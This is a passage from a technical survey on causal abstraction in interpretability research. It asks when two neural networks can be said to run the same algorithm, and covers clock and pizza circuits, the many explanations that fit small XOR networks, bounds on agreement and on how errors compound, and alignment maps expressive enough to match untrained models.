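Zhong and colleagues therefore used other measures. One was distance irrelevance, which is near 0 if the score of the correct answer depends only on a − b and near 1 if a − b has little influence. It was 0.17 for a network with constant attention, which they classed as a pizza, and 0.85 for one with ordinary trainable attention, which they classed as a clock. They also measured how equally sensitive the output scores were to the two inputs. The pizza formula, unlike the clock formula, implies equal sensitivity. The first network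 scored 99.37% and the second 33.36%.

### The case for one shared algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network run the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

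In their account, each neuron responds to an approximate version of such a set, made up of numbers that lie close together when you move round the circle in steps of a fixed size. The network singles out the answer by combining neurons with different step sizes. They fitted simple waves to neurons in clock transformers, pizza transformers and plain feedforward networks with one to four layers. The fits were very good in the first layer of every network, and the networks kept their accuracy when the fitted waves replaced the neurons, across a wide range of training settings. Later transformer layers needed a more complicated wave.

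This doesn't contradict the 2023 result. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of points. One programmer might implement the search with a queue and another with a linked list. They accept that clock and pizza circuits can compute the same features in very different ways, but claim that the circuits match at a higher level.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny the lower-level difference too. They proved that if the activity of first-layer neurons follows simple waves that treat the two inputs symmetrically, their joint activity forms either a disc, as in the pizza algorithm, or a torus (the surface of a ring), but never the clock's circle. They also examined one network of each kind from those Zhong and colleagues had published. In the group of neurons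 they examined in each network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in first-layer activity, and the activity formed a disc.

They also trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. The distributions of these pairs for the constant-attention and trainable-attention networks were 0.03 apart, where 0 means identical. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 away from the distribution for a feedforward network that receives the two inputs side by side and forms a torus. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

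Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' appendices contain evidence that the two attention types do differ. The small difference between them is statistically significant, and the gap on the 2023 sensitivity measure is large, at 0.78. A few first-layer neurons in the trainable-attention networks also respond to a + b in the way the clock algorithm requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that neither of the 2023 measures always distinguishes the two types.

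*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the distinction between clocks and pizzas. It reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every network it tests on modular addition, well inside the clock range. Adding pizza-shaped components to a clock-like description of these networks raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for an artificial pizza. These results are stronger evidence against a pizza than for a clock, because the side-by-side networks, which form a torus, also have high distance irrelevance.

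Whether a clock network and a pizza network are equivalent therefore depends on the H one chooses, and we learn very little from some choices. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle. That map takes two angles to their sum, so it is modular addition written in angles. Any network that puts its inputs on circles and answers correctly computes this map, so finding it in all four is close to finding that they all match the input-output model. The shared disc is more informative, because the side-by-side network doesn't have one.

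### Several algorithms in one network

Besides matching one model at several levels of detail, a single network can match rival models that disagree about its intermediate steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to let them list every candidate explanation.

Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. In one approach, the researchers started from an algorithm and searched all groups of neurons for places where its intermediate steps reached an IIA of 1. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each algorithm. (They left out mappings contained in a larger one.)

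In the other approach, they started from the network and looked for circuits, meaning subsets of neurons and connections that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 that made no errors, then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in every way consistent with its activations. This gave 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

For a second XOR network, they listed all 56 formulas for XOR that fit its depth, not counting changes in the order of terms. Four reached an IIA of 1, each in more than one place.

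| Formula for XOR | Perfect mappings |
|---|---|
| (not both) and (at least one) | 2 |
| not (both or neither) | 2 |
| (not (both or neither)) and (at least one) | 4 |
| not ((both or neither) or neither) | 4 |

These four amount to two distinct algorithms. The first two use the same neurons and differ only in which activation counts as 0 and which as 1, since "both" is the opposite of "not both". The last two are related in the same way. One of the two algorithms computes XOR in the second hidden layer and then combines it with a further condition that is redundant on ordinary inputs. The algorithms still differ in how many steps they attribute to the network, and IIA gives no basis for choosing between them.

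Fewer than 2% of the other networks trained in the study had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In the basic setup, each network matched an average of 2.7 algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Training to a lower error ruled out a few algorithms but did not change the number of places in the network where each algorithm matched.

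When comparing networks, the number of algorithms matters more than the number of places where they could run, since two networks could run the same algorithm in different neurons. It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but they could not search the rest of the network. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

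### Reporting the rivals that failed

Suppose networks A and B both match H and also match a rival model, H′, with different intermediate steps. The shared-model test then implies that the networks run both models' algorithms, and gives no reason to prefer either description. If only A matches H′, the networks differ in a way that testing H alone would not reveal. The pairs and copying networks differ in this way when H′ includes the identity of x₁ as an extra variable.

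Anyone claiming that two networks share H should therefore also report which rival models failed and how they scored on each network. For the trained equality network, the perfect score for "both equalities" is stronger evidence because the model that carries the first object's identity scored close to chance. A rival is useful only if it predicts a different output from H for at least one intervention in the test set.

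*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. It begins with all candidate models that fit the ordinary data. At each step, the experimenter picks an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, performs it on the real system and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. The procedure stops when the remaining candidates agree on every intervention within a set cost limit. If the true model was among the original candidates, those that remain also agree with it on all these interventions.

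The researchers tried it on image classifiers trained on digits whose colour varied with the size of the number. The classifiers made no errors on held-out images, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the answers didn't match the digits' shapes 26% of the time. Determining which features a network used took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

The guarantee depends on the list of candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, some certificates were wrong without any warning, although 20 extra random interventions exposed 69% of the wrong ones. The candidates that survive elimination may still differ on interventions that take more resources to run. To compare two networks, one could run the elimination on each and compare which candidates survive. This is more informative than showing that both networks match a single model H.

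### Does there have to be one true algorithm?

One reply is that whether two programs run the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and a program that runs Adam must also fix details such as the learning rate. Two programs can therefore run the same algorithm at one level of detail and different algorithms at a finer level.

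Méloux and colleagues consider a similar position, that several explanations are acceptable as long as each helps to predict or control the network. They note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend a minimal notion of implementation along these lines and test it on an awkward case. Their circuit M* computes D₁ = eq(x₁, x₂), computes the final answer D₂ directly from all four inputs, and outputs it. M* never computes the second equality, and changing D₁ has no effect on the output. Yet eq(D₁, D₂) always equals the second equality, so a change of variables turns M* into the "both equalities" model, but interventions become complicated. For example, setting B₁ to 1 requires fixing D₁ at 1 and replacing the function that computes D₂ with eq(x₃, x₄).

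They accept that M* implements the model in this minimal sense, because the model correctly predicts the effect of each such intervention. But they add that not every true claim of implementation explains much, since researchers usually want to know how a system will behave on untried inputs or after further training, and minimal implementation isn't enough to predict that. They expect better predictions when H's variables correspond to parts that the network uses, and cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task.

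The reply lets us keep the shared-model test, but we have to give up reading (c). The test then shows only that the networks are "equivalent at the level of H, for the inputs and interventions tested", which is too weak to let us predict one network's behavior from the other's. For example, when objects are 0 or 1, the pairs and copying networks both match "both equalities" exactly. On the new input (2, 2, 3, 3), where both pairs are equal, the pairs network correctly answers "same". But the copying network's detector for (1, 1, 0, 1) computes 2 + 2 + (1 − 3) + 3 − 3 = 2, so that network wrongly answers "different".

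## Why do approximate matches not carry over from one network to the next?

Two exact matches to H guarantee that the networks respond alike to matched interventions. When the scores are below 1, it is less clear what two matches imply about the networks. The answer depends on whether matching is transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C. For example, "is taller than" is transitive, but "lives within a mile of" is not. Whether "matches" is transitive depends on which relation the word refers to.

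### Four relations

| Relation | Transitive? |
|---|---|
| One model is an exact abstraction of another | yes |
| Two networks both reach a threshold t against one fixed H | yes |
| Two networks have a direct agreement of at least t | no |
| Two networks both match some non-trivial model exactly | no |

Geiger and colleagues note that two exact transformations in a row make another exact transformation, a result that goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues. For example, "both equalities" is an exact abstraction of the hand-built pairs network, and "left equality" is an exact abstraction of "both equalities". So "left equality" must also be an exact abstraction of the pairs network, and no further experiments are needed to show it. But this reasoning only goes from more detailed models to less detailed ones, so it doesn't link two networks when neither is an abstraction of the other.

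The shared-model test counts two networks as equivalent if each matches the high-level model closely enough to pass a threshold. This relation is transitive by construction, because if A and B both pass, and B and C both pass, then A and C have both passed. But passing together reveals little about how two networks relate, since each network's score doesn't depend on the other network.

Suppose an experimenter performs ten matched interventions on three networks, A, B and C, and compares their outputs directly. A and B differ only on the third intervention, and B and C differ only on the seventh. Each of these pairs agrees on nine of the ten, but A and C differ on both the third and the seventh, so they agree on only eight. If a match requires at least 90% agreement, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C.

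Two networks can each share a non-trivial model with a third network without sharing one with each other, even when every match is exact. For example, the left-first network compares only the first pair separately, and a right-first network compares only the second pair separately. Suppose the permitted alignment maps assign groups of hidden neurons to variables, and a model counts as non-trivial if it contains B₁ or B₂. The pairs network then shares the "left equality" model with the left-first network and the "right equality" model with the right-first network. But the left-first network has no group of neurons for B₂ and the right-first network has none for B₁, so those two share only the input-output model. The argument requires a fixed class of maps, since a wider class might supply the missing variables.

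### How much two matching networks can disagree

Although direct agreement isn't transitive, two scores against the same H do limit how far the networks can differ. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of A and B, meaning 1 minus the IIA of each, measured on the same interventions. H gives one output per intervention. Wherever A and B give different outputs, at least one of them must therefore differ from H. The share of disagreements is at most e₁ + e₂, so

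direct agreement ≥ 1 − e₁ − e₂

Two networks that each score 0.90 against H agree with each other on at least 80% of interventions. The ten-intervention example, with H in place of B, is the worst case.

The actual figure depends on whether the errors coincide. If only two outputs are possible, two networks that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Writing s for the share of interventions on which both are wrong, we get

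direct agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2s

Suppose two networks each match the causal model in 90% of cases, and their errors are independent. Both match it in 81% of cases, and both fail in 1% (0.10 × 0.10). If there are only two possible outputs, the networks give the same wrong answer whenever both fail, so they agree with each other in 82% of cases. With more possible outputs, their wrong answers may differ, so agreement is between 81% and 82%.

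| IIA of A | IIA of B | Lowest possible agreement | Independent errors, two outputs | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.820 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.700 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.00 |

Two networks with scores of 0.75 may agree only half the time. They may also agree perfectly, if they depart from H in the same places. In that case, H is a poor description of something the networks do share. The bound can also be used to calculate what scores would guarantee a chosen level of agreement.

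The worst case can occur even between two copies of the hand-built network with binary objects. The first copy uses the "single neurons" alignment that scored 0.69, which assigns h₁ to B₁ and h₃ to B₂. The second assigns h₂ to B₁ and h₄ to B₂, and by symmetry it has the same score, which is exactly 0.6875. The first map goes wrong when the source pair is (0, 1) and the base pair is not, or when the source pair is equal and the base pair is (0, 1). The second map goes wrong in the same situations with (1, 0) in place of (0, 1). The errors never coincide, so direct agreement is exactly 1 − 0.3125 − 0.3125 = 0.375, although the two networks have identical weights. Direct agreement therefore depends on the alignment maps as well as the networks, and a low figure doesn't prove that the networks differ.

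Longer chains weaken the guarantee further. If each network in a chain of n links agrees with the next on a share 1 − e of cases, the first and last networks agree on at least 1 − ne. For e = 0.10, that minimum is 0.80 after two links, 0.50 after five and 0 after ten. If the differences are independent and there are only two possible outputs, the agreement is ½(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ), which gives 0.82, 0.66 and 0.55 for the same chain lengths.

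The shared-model test has an advantage here because any two networks are only two links apart, through H, however many networks are added. For example, Grant and colleagues' scores of 0.95 for GRUs and 0.99 for LSTMs would guarantee a direct agreement of at least 0.94 if both came from the same interventions. Comparing each checkpoint of a training run only with the previous one would instead create a long chain.

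### Errors that add up

The same question arises when one approximate abstraction follows another. Geiger and colleagues' measure of how approximate an abstraction is requires three choices: a way to compare a translated network state with a state of H, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the comparisons into one number. For IIA, the comparison is whether the outputs are equal, and the statistic is the average.

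According to Geiger and colleagues, the definition in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) instead uses the largest distance over all interventions and needs no probability distribution over them. The modeller chooses how to measure distance between states of H, and H is an approximate abstraction to within α if the largest distance is at most α. Setting α to 0 gives the exact condition.

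Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to letting the modeller choose the distance, because the modeller must then decide how much each high-level variable matters before knowing whether the variables are any good. And a modeller who knows the intended use well enough to choose a distance could test the model on that use directly. They compare probability distributions instead, and they want small errors at every step of simplification to guarantee a small error overall. Modellers often simplify in steps, and without this guarantee they can't safely check each new model only against the previous one.

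The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how two distributions differ, can be larger over two simplification steps than the sum of its values at each step. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of a model of a room with two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, and a temperature from 1 to 100. The first simplification deletes the effect of one air conditioner, and the second deletes the effect of the other. With both machines at setting 100, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for both together, more than twice the sum. The original model predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the final model in 1.2% (the paper prints 0.01%, which does not match the model as defined). Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the divergence can be arbitrarily small at each step and still be arbitrarily large overall.

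They therefore use the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two distributions someone draws a value from. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the value carries about the coin flip, and the distance is its square root. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no value in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. In the air-conditioner example, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42.

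A transformation in their framework has three parts. It assigns low-level variables to each high-level variable, and it gives a function for reading off the high-level values. It also includes an intervention kernel, a rule that turns each high-level intervention into a probability distribution over low-level ones. To find the error, one picks a high-level intervention, goes down through the kernel, runs the low-level model, reads the result back up and compares it with what the high-level model predicts. The error of the transformation is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance over all high-level interventions. If f leads from a network A to H, and g leads from H to a still simpler model G, then

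error(f followed by g) ≤ error(f) + error(g)

The proof uses the triangle inequality and the fact that applying the same further step to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them. The first error therefore does not grow when g translates it to a higher level. Some distances lack this second property. For example, a distance that depends on scale doubles if the next level places the same two values twice as far apart.

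*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) proves the same kind of bound for four measures of error. The measures differ in the level at which the intervention starts (high or low) and the level at which one compares the results. All four assume finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and the overall error is again the worst case.

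They also show that errors do not combine in this way within a single abstraction. A high-level model can correctly predict the effect of X on Y and of Y on Z but still mispredict the effect of X on Z, because X may also affect Z directly. It can also be accurate for interventions on W₁ alone and on W₂ alone but inaccurate for interventions on both together. For interchange interventions, this means that good scores for swapping B₁ and B₂ separately don't guarantee a good score for swapping both at once.

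IIA is an average, so a bound on average error is more directly useful. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove one in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, using total variation distance, the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. When a network and H each give one definite output, this distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so its average over interventions is 1 − IIA. If a network matches H at 0.90 and H matches G at 0.95, the network matches G at 0.85 or better.

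Unlike the worst-case theorems, this result assumes that the intervention distributions fit together, so that drawing interventions on G and translating them down gives the same mix of interventions on H that the experimenter used to score the network. Méloux and colleagues give a sufficient condition: interventions are drawn evenly, and every high-level value corresponds to the same number of low-level states. Even the hand-built network with binary objects fails this condition, since one state of h₁ and h₂ stands for "equal" and two stand for "unequal".

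Méloux and colleagues write that the 2023 measures do not preserve composition. That is true within a single abstraction, as the examples with X, Y and Z show, but the 2023 paper proves the additive bound for stacked abstractions.

### Going back down to a second network

These theorems all cover steps up to higher-level models, from A to H to G. Comparing networks A and B through H requires a step up from A to H and then a step down from H to B. The downward step isn't a transformation in Rischel and Weichwald's sense, because a transformation must give each target variable at least one source variable that no other target variable uses, and H has far fewer variables than B has neurons.

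Going from H down to a network also means choosing one of the many network states that stand for each value of H. If the match is exact, the choice doesn't matter, because every state that stands for a value has the effect H predicts. If the match is only approximate, some of those states may have a different effect, so whether H's prediction holds can depend on the choice.

To see this, replace 0.99 with 0.65 in the output of the hand-built network, and let the objects be whole numbers from 0 to 5. Write d₁ for the distance h₁ + h₂ and d₂ for the distance h₃ + h₄. The network answers "different" when

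|d₁ − d₂| > 0.65 × (d₁ + d₂)

This gives the right answer unless one distance is 5 and the other is 1. In that case both pairs are unequal, so the answer should be "same", but the distances differ by 4, which is greater than 3.9. The network's IIA against "both equalities" is 0.97 when bases and sources are drawn evenly from all inputs.

Suppose that B₁ has the value "unequal" in network A, and an experimenter wants to set it to "unequal" in this network too, on a base where the second pair is 1 apart. H predicts "same". Ten states of h₁ and h₂ stand for "unequal", from (1, 0) to (5, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 5). The error rate depends on which of these states the experimenter uses.

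| How the experimenter chooses the state for "unequal" | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Always (1, 0) | 0% |
| From a random source with an unequal first pair | 6.7% |
| Evenly from the ten states | 20% |
| Always (5, 0) | 100% |

All four rows use the same network, alignment map and value of H. With 0.99 in place of 0.65, every row would be 0%.

In Rischel and Weichwald's approach, the modeller still chooses which interventions to include, but must state that choice in the intervention kernel. For total cholesterol, the error is small if the kernel includes only diets that change LDL and HDL in similar ways, and larger if it includes every diet.

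Another approach is to choose evenly, as in the third row. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, justify this by Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. In their 2023 paper, they concede that an even spread may be physically meaningless. In the example, the even spread triples the error because inputs rarely produce a distance of 5.

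The result of spreading probability evenly also depends on the number of steps. Suppose one value of G covers two values of H, one of which covers a single network state and the other three. Spreading the probability from G to H and then to the network gives the single state 1/2 and each of the other three 1/6. Spreading it directly from G to the network gives all four states 1/4. The 2023 proofs use the two-step version for the measures that go down. The two versions agree if each value of H covers the same number of network states, which Méloux and colleagues give as a sufficient condition.

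Méloux and colleagues define two versions of their error measure. One samples interventions on the high-level model and maps them down to the low-level model, while the other samples low-level interventions and maps them up. The two versions are zero in exactly the same cases, but they can give different values when the match is imperfect.

The bound on direct agreement avoids this problem because both networks receive the same source input, and each produces its own state for the variable. The bound holds for interchange interventions, but not for interventions without a source input. If an experimenter adds a hand-made vector to A's activations, H can specify at most which value the vector represents, and the experimenter still has to choose a state for B.

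### Averages and rare cases

The bound 1 − e₁ − e₂ also requires both error rates to come from the same interventions or the same distribution. For example, the first copy of the hand-built network has h₁ assigned to B₁, and the second has h₂. If the first copy is tested only with sources whose first pair is (1, 0), and the second only with sources whose first pair is (0, 1), each scores 1.00 on swaps of B₁. With all bases equally likely, the copies agree on only a quarter of the interventions from either set of sources, although the bound would seem to guarantee perfect agreement.

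We can correct the bound if we know how much the two distributions differ. Suppose A's interventions come from a distribution P and B's from a distribution Q, with a total variation distance of δ between them. B's error rate under P is then at most e₂ + δ, so under P

direct agreement ≥ 1 − e₁ − e₂ − δ

In the example, the two sets of sources do not overlap, so δ is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee of agreement. The MIB benchmark has a milder form of this problem because each language model is scored on its own set of examples. For the position variable on the colour questions, Gemma scores 93% and Llama 91%. These scores would guarantee at least 84% agreement if both models had been tested on identical interventions, but they guarantee less because the sets differ.

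Error can also depend on the distribution of inputs, or more generally of any variables set outside the causal model. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, note that methods for learning abstractions usually assume one fixed distribution. No finite amount of data can establish a match under every possible distribution. They propose taking the worst case over all distributions within a set distance of the observed one, while averaging over interventions. If two networks both have low error under every distribution in such a set, the bound on direct agreement holds for each of those distributions.

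Another option is to measure the worst-case error over interventions, as Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern do. This doesn't depend on how often each intervention occurs, so rare errors still count. But when each run is scored only as a match or a mismatch, a single mismatch raises the worst-case error to 1. A network that fails once in a million runs then has the same error as one that always fails. Worst-case error is more informative for comparing output probabilities, although sampling can easily miss the worst intervention. Méloux and colleagues chose the average partly because it is easier to estimate from samples.

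An average has the opposite weakness. For example, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is a century year not divisible by 400. Suppose H has two variables, L for "divisible by 4" and E for "exceptional century", and outputs "leap year" when L is true and E is false. Network A follows the whole rule. Network B checks only divisibility by 4, and its alignment map assigns E to a neuron that has no effect on the output.

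If years are drawn evenly from a 400-year cycle, swapping E exposes the difference only when the base is divisible by 4 and the source is one of the three exceptional centuries. That happens in 1/4 × 3/400 of cases, or about 0.19%. Network B therefore has an IIA of 0.998 for a variable it doesn't compute, which is higher than its task accuracy of 0.9925. The two networks also agree directly on 99.8% of the swaps, but they disagree in every case where E matters.

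An experimenter who samples at random would need about 1,600 swaps of E for a 95% chance of seeing even one such error. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that the number of interventions needed to detect a wrong explanation is inversely proportional to how often it fails. Choosing interventions on which the variable matters requires far fewer swaps. If the experimenter uses only bases divisible by 4 and takes half the sources from exceptional centuries, network B's score for E falls from 0.998 to 0.50.

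## Can the choice of alignment map hide different mechanisms?

The shared-model test fits a separate alignment map to each network. If two networks work differently, differences between their maps may compensate, and both networks can then score highly against the same high-level causal model H. Whether this can happen depends on which maps the experimenter allows.

### A map that does the missing step

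The smallest example is the circuit M* from Geiger and colleagues' paper on computational explanation. M* computes the first equality, D₁, and the final answer, D₂, but never the second equality. M denotes a circuit that is itself the "both equalities" model.

To match M* to H, the experimenter recodes its two internal values as

B₁ = D₁  B₂ = eq(D₁, D₂)

The recoding is invertible, since D₁ = B₁ and D₂ = eq(B₁, B₂). Take the base (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (0, 1, 0, 0), and swap B₁:

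1. On the base, D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which the map recodes as B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0.
2. On the source, B₁ = 0. Putting this value into the base run gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0.
3. The inverse map turns these values into D₁ = 0 and D₂ = eq(0, 0) = 1.
4. M* copies D₂ to the output, so the answer is "same", as H predicts.

The same steps succeed for every base and source, and for swaps of B₂. M* therefore has an IIA of 1.00, and its direct agreement with M is also 1.00.

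But M* did almost none of the computation in H. The map computed the second equality when it recoded D₁ and D₂, and its inverse then compared the two equalities, which is the last step of H. Without the recoding, swapping D₁ never changes M*'s output, and the IIA for B₁ is 0.50 on evenly drawn binary inputs.

A rotation cannot replace this recoding. After a linear swap, the number that M* copies to the output is the sum of a base part and a source part. No threshold on such a sum can reproduce H, for the same reason that the table network failed to match "left equality". M and M* are therefore equivalent if the experimenter allows non-linear maps, but not if only linear maps are allowed.

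The difference matters when the task changes. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has learned the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, then sees arrows in place of the faces. A child who works like M needs only a way to tell whether two arrows match and can keep the rest of the method, but one who works like M* would have to relearn D₂ as a function of all four objects.

### Every algorithm in every network

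Philosophers knew a version of this problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) criticised the view that a physical system runs a program whenever one can pair its states with the program's. Such pairings are so easy to construct that, on that view, even a rock would count as running any program. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts with the right causal relations among them. Causal abstraction has similar requirements, so it might seem to avoid the objection.

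Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it does not. They let the alignment map be any invertible function of each layer's activations. Every algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
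2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to hold the algorithm. It has a neuron for each variable, in an order that fits the order of the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
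5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they take on actual inputs, which are the interventions that IIA counts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding errors. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a trained equality network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow to make every token the top choice, although earlier work found that this rarely happens in practice.

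The hand-built pairs network violates the second assumption because its first layer doesn't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1). So no map of that layer, however complicated, can match a model that carries the identity of x₁ forward.

### How the proof works

For example, the equality task with binary objects has 16 inputs, which we can number from 0 to 15 by reading each one as a binary number, so that (0, 1, 0, 0) is 4 and (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13. Suppose a layer has three neurons and gives every input different activations. The map can then recode the activations for input n as (n, n, n), where the first coordinate stands for B₁, the second stands for B₂ and the third is spare. The network behaves the same on ordinary runs, because the inverse map restores the original activations.

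Suppose we swap B₁, with input 13 as the base and input 4 as the source. The recoded vector becomes (4, 13, 13). No input produces this vector, so we can choose where the inverse map sends it. Input 4 has B₁ = 0 and input 13 has B₂ = 0, so H outputs "same". We therefore choose an activation vector for which the network also outputs "same". The third assumption guarantees that one exists.

To stay invertible, the map must send each mixed vector to a different destination. There are always enough destinations, because a tiny change to an activation vector doesn't change the network's answer, so each answer has a continuous range of vectors that produce it. The mixed vectors can be listed one by one, so they can't use up that range. The full proof repeats the construction for each layer in turn.

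The inverse map in this proof amounts to a complete table of H's answers. The network contributes only the last step, turning a chosen activation vector into an answer, much as M* contributed only a copy. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. The constructed map doesn't have to be continuous, so it may send neighbouring vectors to distant points. The maps that experimenters train by gradient descent are continuous, and the theorem doesn't show that a suitable continuous map always exists.

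### Maps that match untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested what trainable maps can do. They compared three kinds:

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are. A search then assigns neurons to each variable, one at a time.
- The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS.
- The non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network that one can run backwards. Each of its layers splits the activations into two halves and adds to one half a non-linear function of the other. Subtracting the same function undoes the step.

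The first experiments used an equality network with three layers of 16 neurons. The researchers fitted each map on 1,280,000 interventions and tested it on 10,000 others. With linear maps, the scores for "both equalities" and "left equality" were much lower in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers. The finding that the network represents the equalities in its first layer but not in its third therefore holds only for linear maps.

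When applied to an untrained network of the same kind, the most complex RevNet reached an IIA of over 80% against "both equalities" on the test interventions, although the network had learned nothing about the task.

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from all stages of training. The task was indirect-object identification. For example, the model should continue "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to" with "Ann". The causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the causal model outputs the other person's name. If the giver in the source sentence is the first person named, copying the variable's value from that sentence into the example should change the answer from "Ann" to "Bob".

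Of the four model sizes tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. But RevNets matched the causal model almost perfectly to even the untrained versions of all four. The table shows how the alignment map affected the result for the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during the training of Pythia 410M |
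|---|---|
| Linear | rises roughly with task accuracy, close to perfect only at the end |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | near-perfect from the start, except for a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 8 layers | near-perfect at every step |

With eight-layer RevNets as alignment maps, the trained model and its untrained version would pass the shared-model test for equivalence. Evaluating on held-out interventions, the usual safeguard against overfitting, did not prevent this.

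Requiring both networks to solve the task would exclude the untrained model, but it only enforces the fifth assumption. The theorem still applies to networks that solve the task, so with unrestricted maps, any two networks that meet the assumptions match every H for that task. A shared match is then no more informative than a match to the input-output model, even if H has many intermediate variables.

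### Can gradient descent find such maps?

One reply to the theorem is that a map may exist without anyone being able to learn it. The third causal model in the equality experiments supports this. It carries the identity of the first object forward, and its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The RevNet reached only 55% even on the interventions used for fitting. When the researchers cut the fitting data to 1,000 interventions, it reached over 99% on them, so it could apparently memorise the answers for a small set of interventions but not for a large one.

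The trained network retained the objects' identities but made them hard to recover. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two inputs with the same pair of equalities was about 0.0003. The smallest distance between two inputs that differed in at least one equality was about 0.015, some 45 times as large. A map that recovers the first object must therefore magnify very small differences.

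Geiger and colleagues stress that Sutter and colleagues found the maps hard to learn, even with many-layered reversible networks (RevNets). That fits the first-object model well, but the RevNets succeeded on held-out interventions for the other two models and for Pythia. A map's limited capacity can rule out some false matches, but an experimenter can't know beforehand which ones.

One of these maps also learned in a suspicious way. When it was fitted to the smallest untrained Pythia, the loss barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. Networks often show this pattern when they learn a task after a long period without progress, so the map itself may have been learning to solve the task.

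A harder test did separate the trained model from the untrained one. In the main experiments, the fitting and test data shared no sentences, but they did share names. When the researchers used entirely different names in the two sets, the RevNet no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still scored perfectly, and a linear map also did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the first result depended on memorised names, although it comes from one task and one size of model.

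### Does the map predict anything new?

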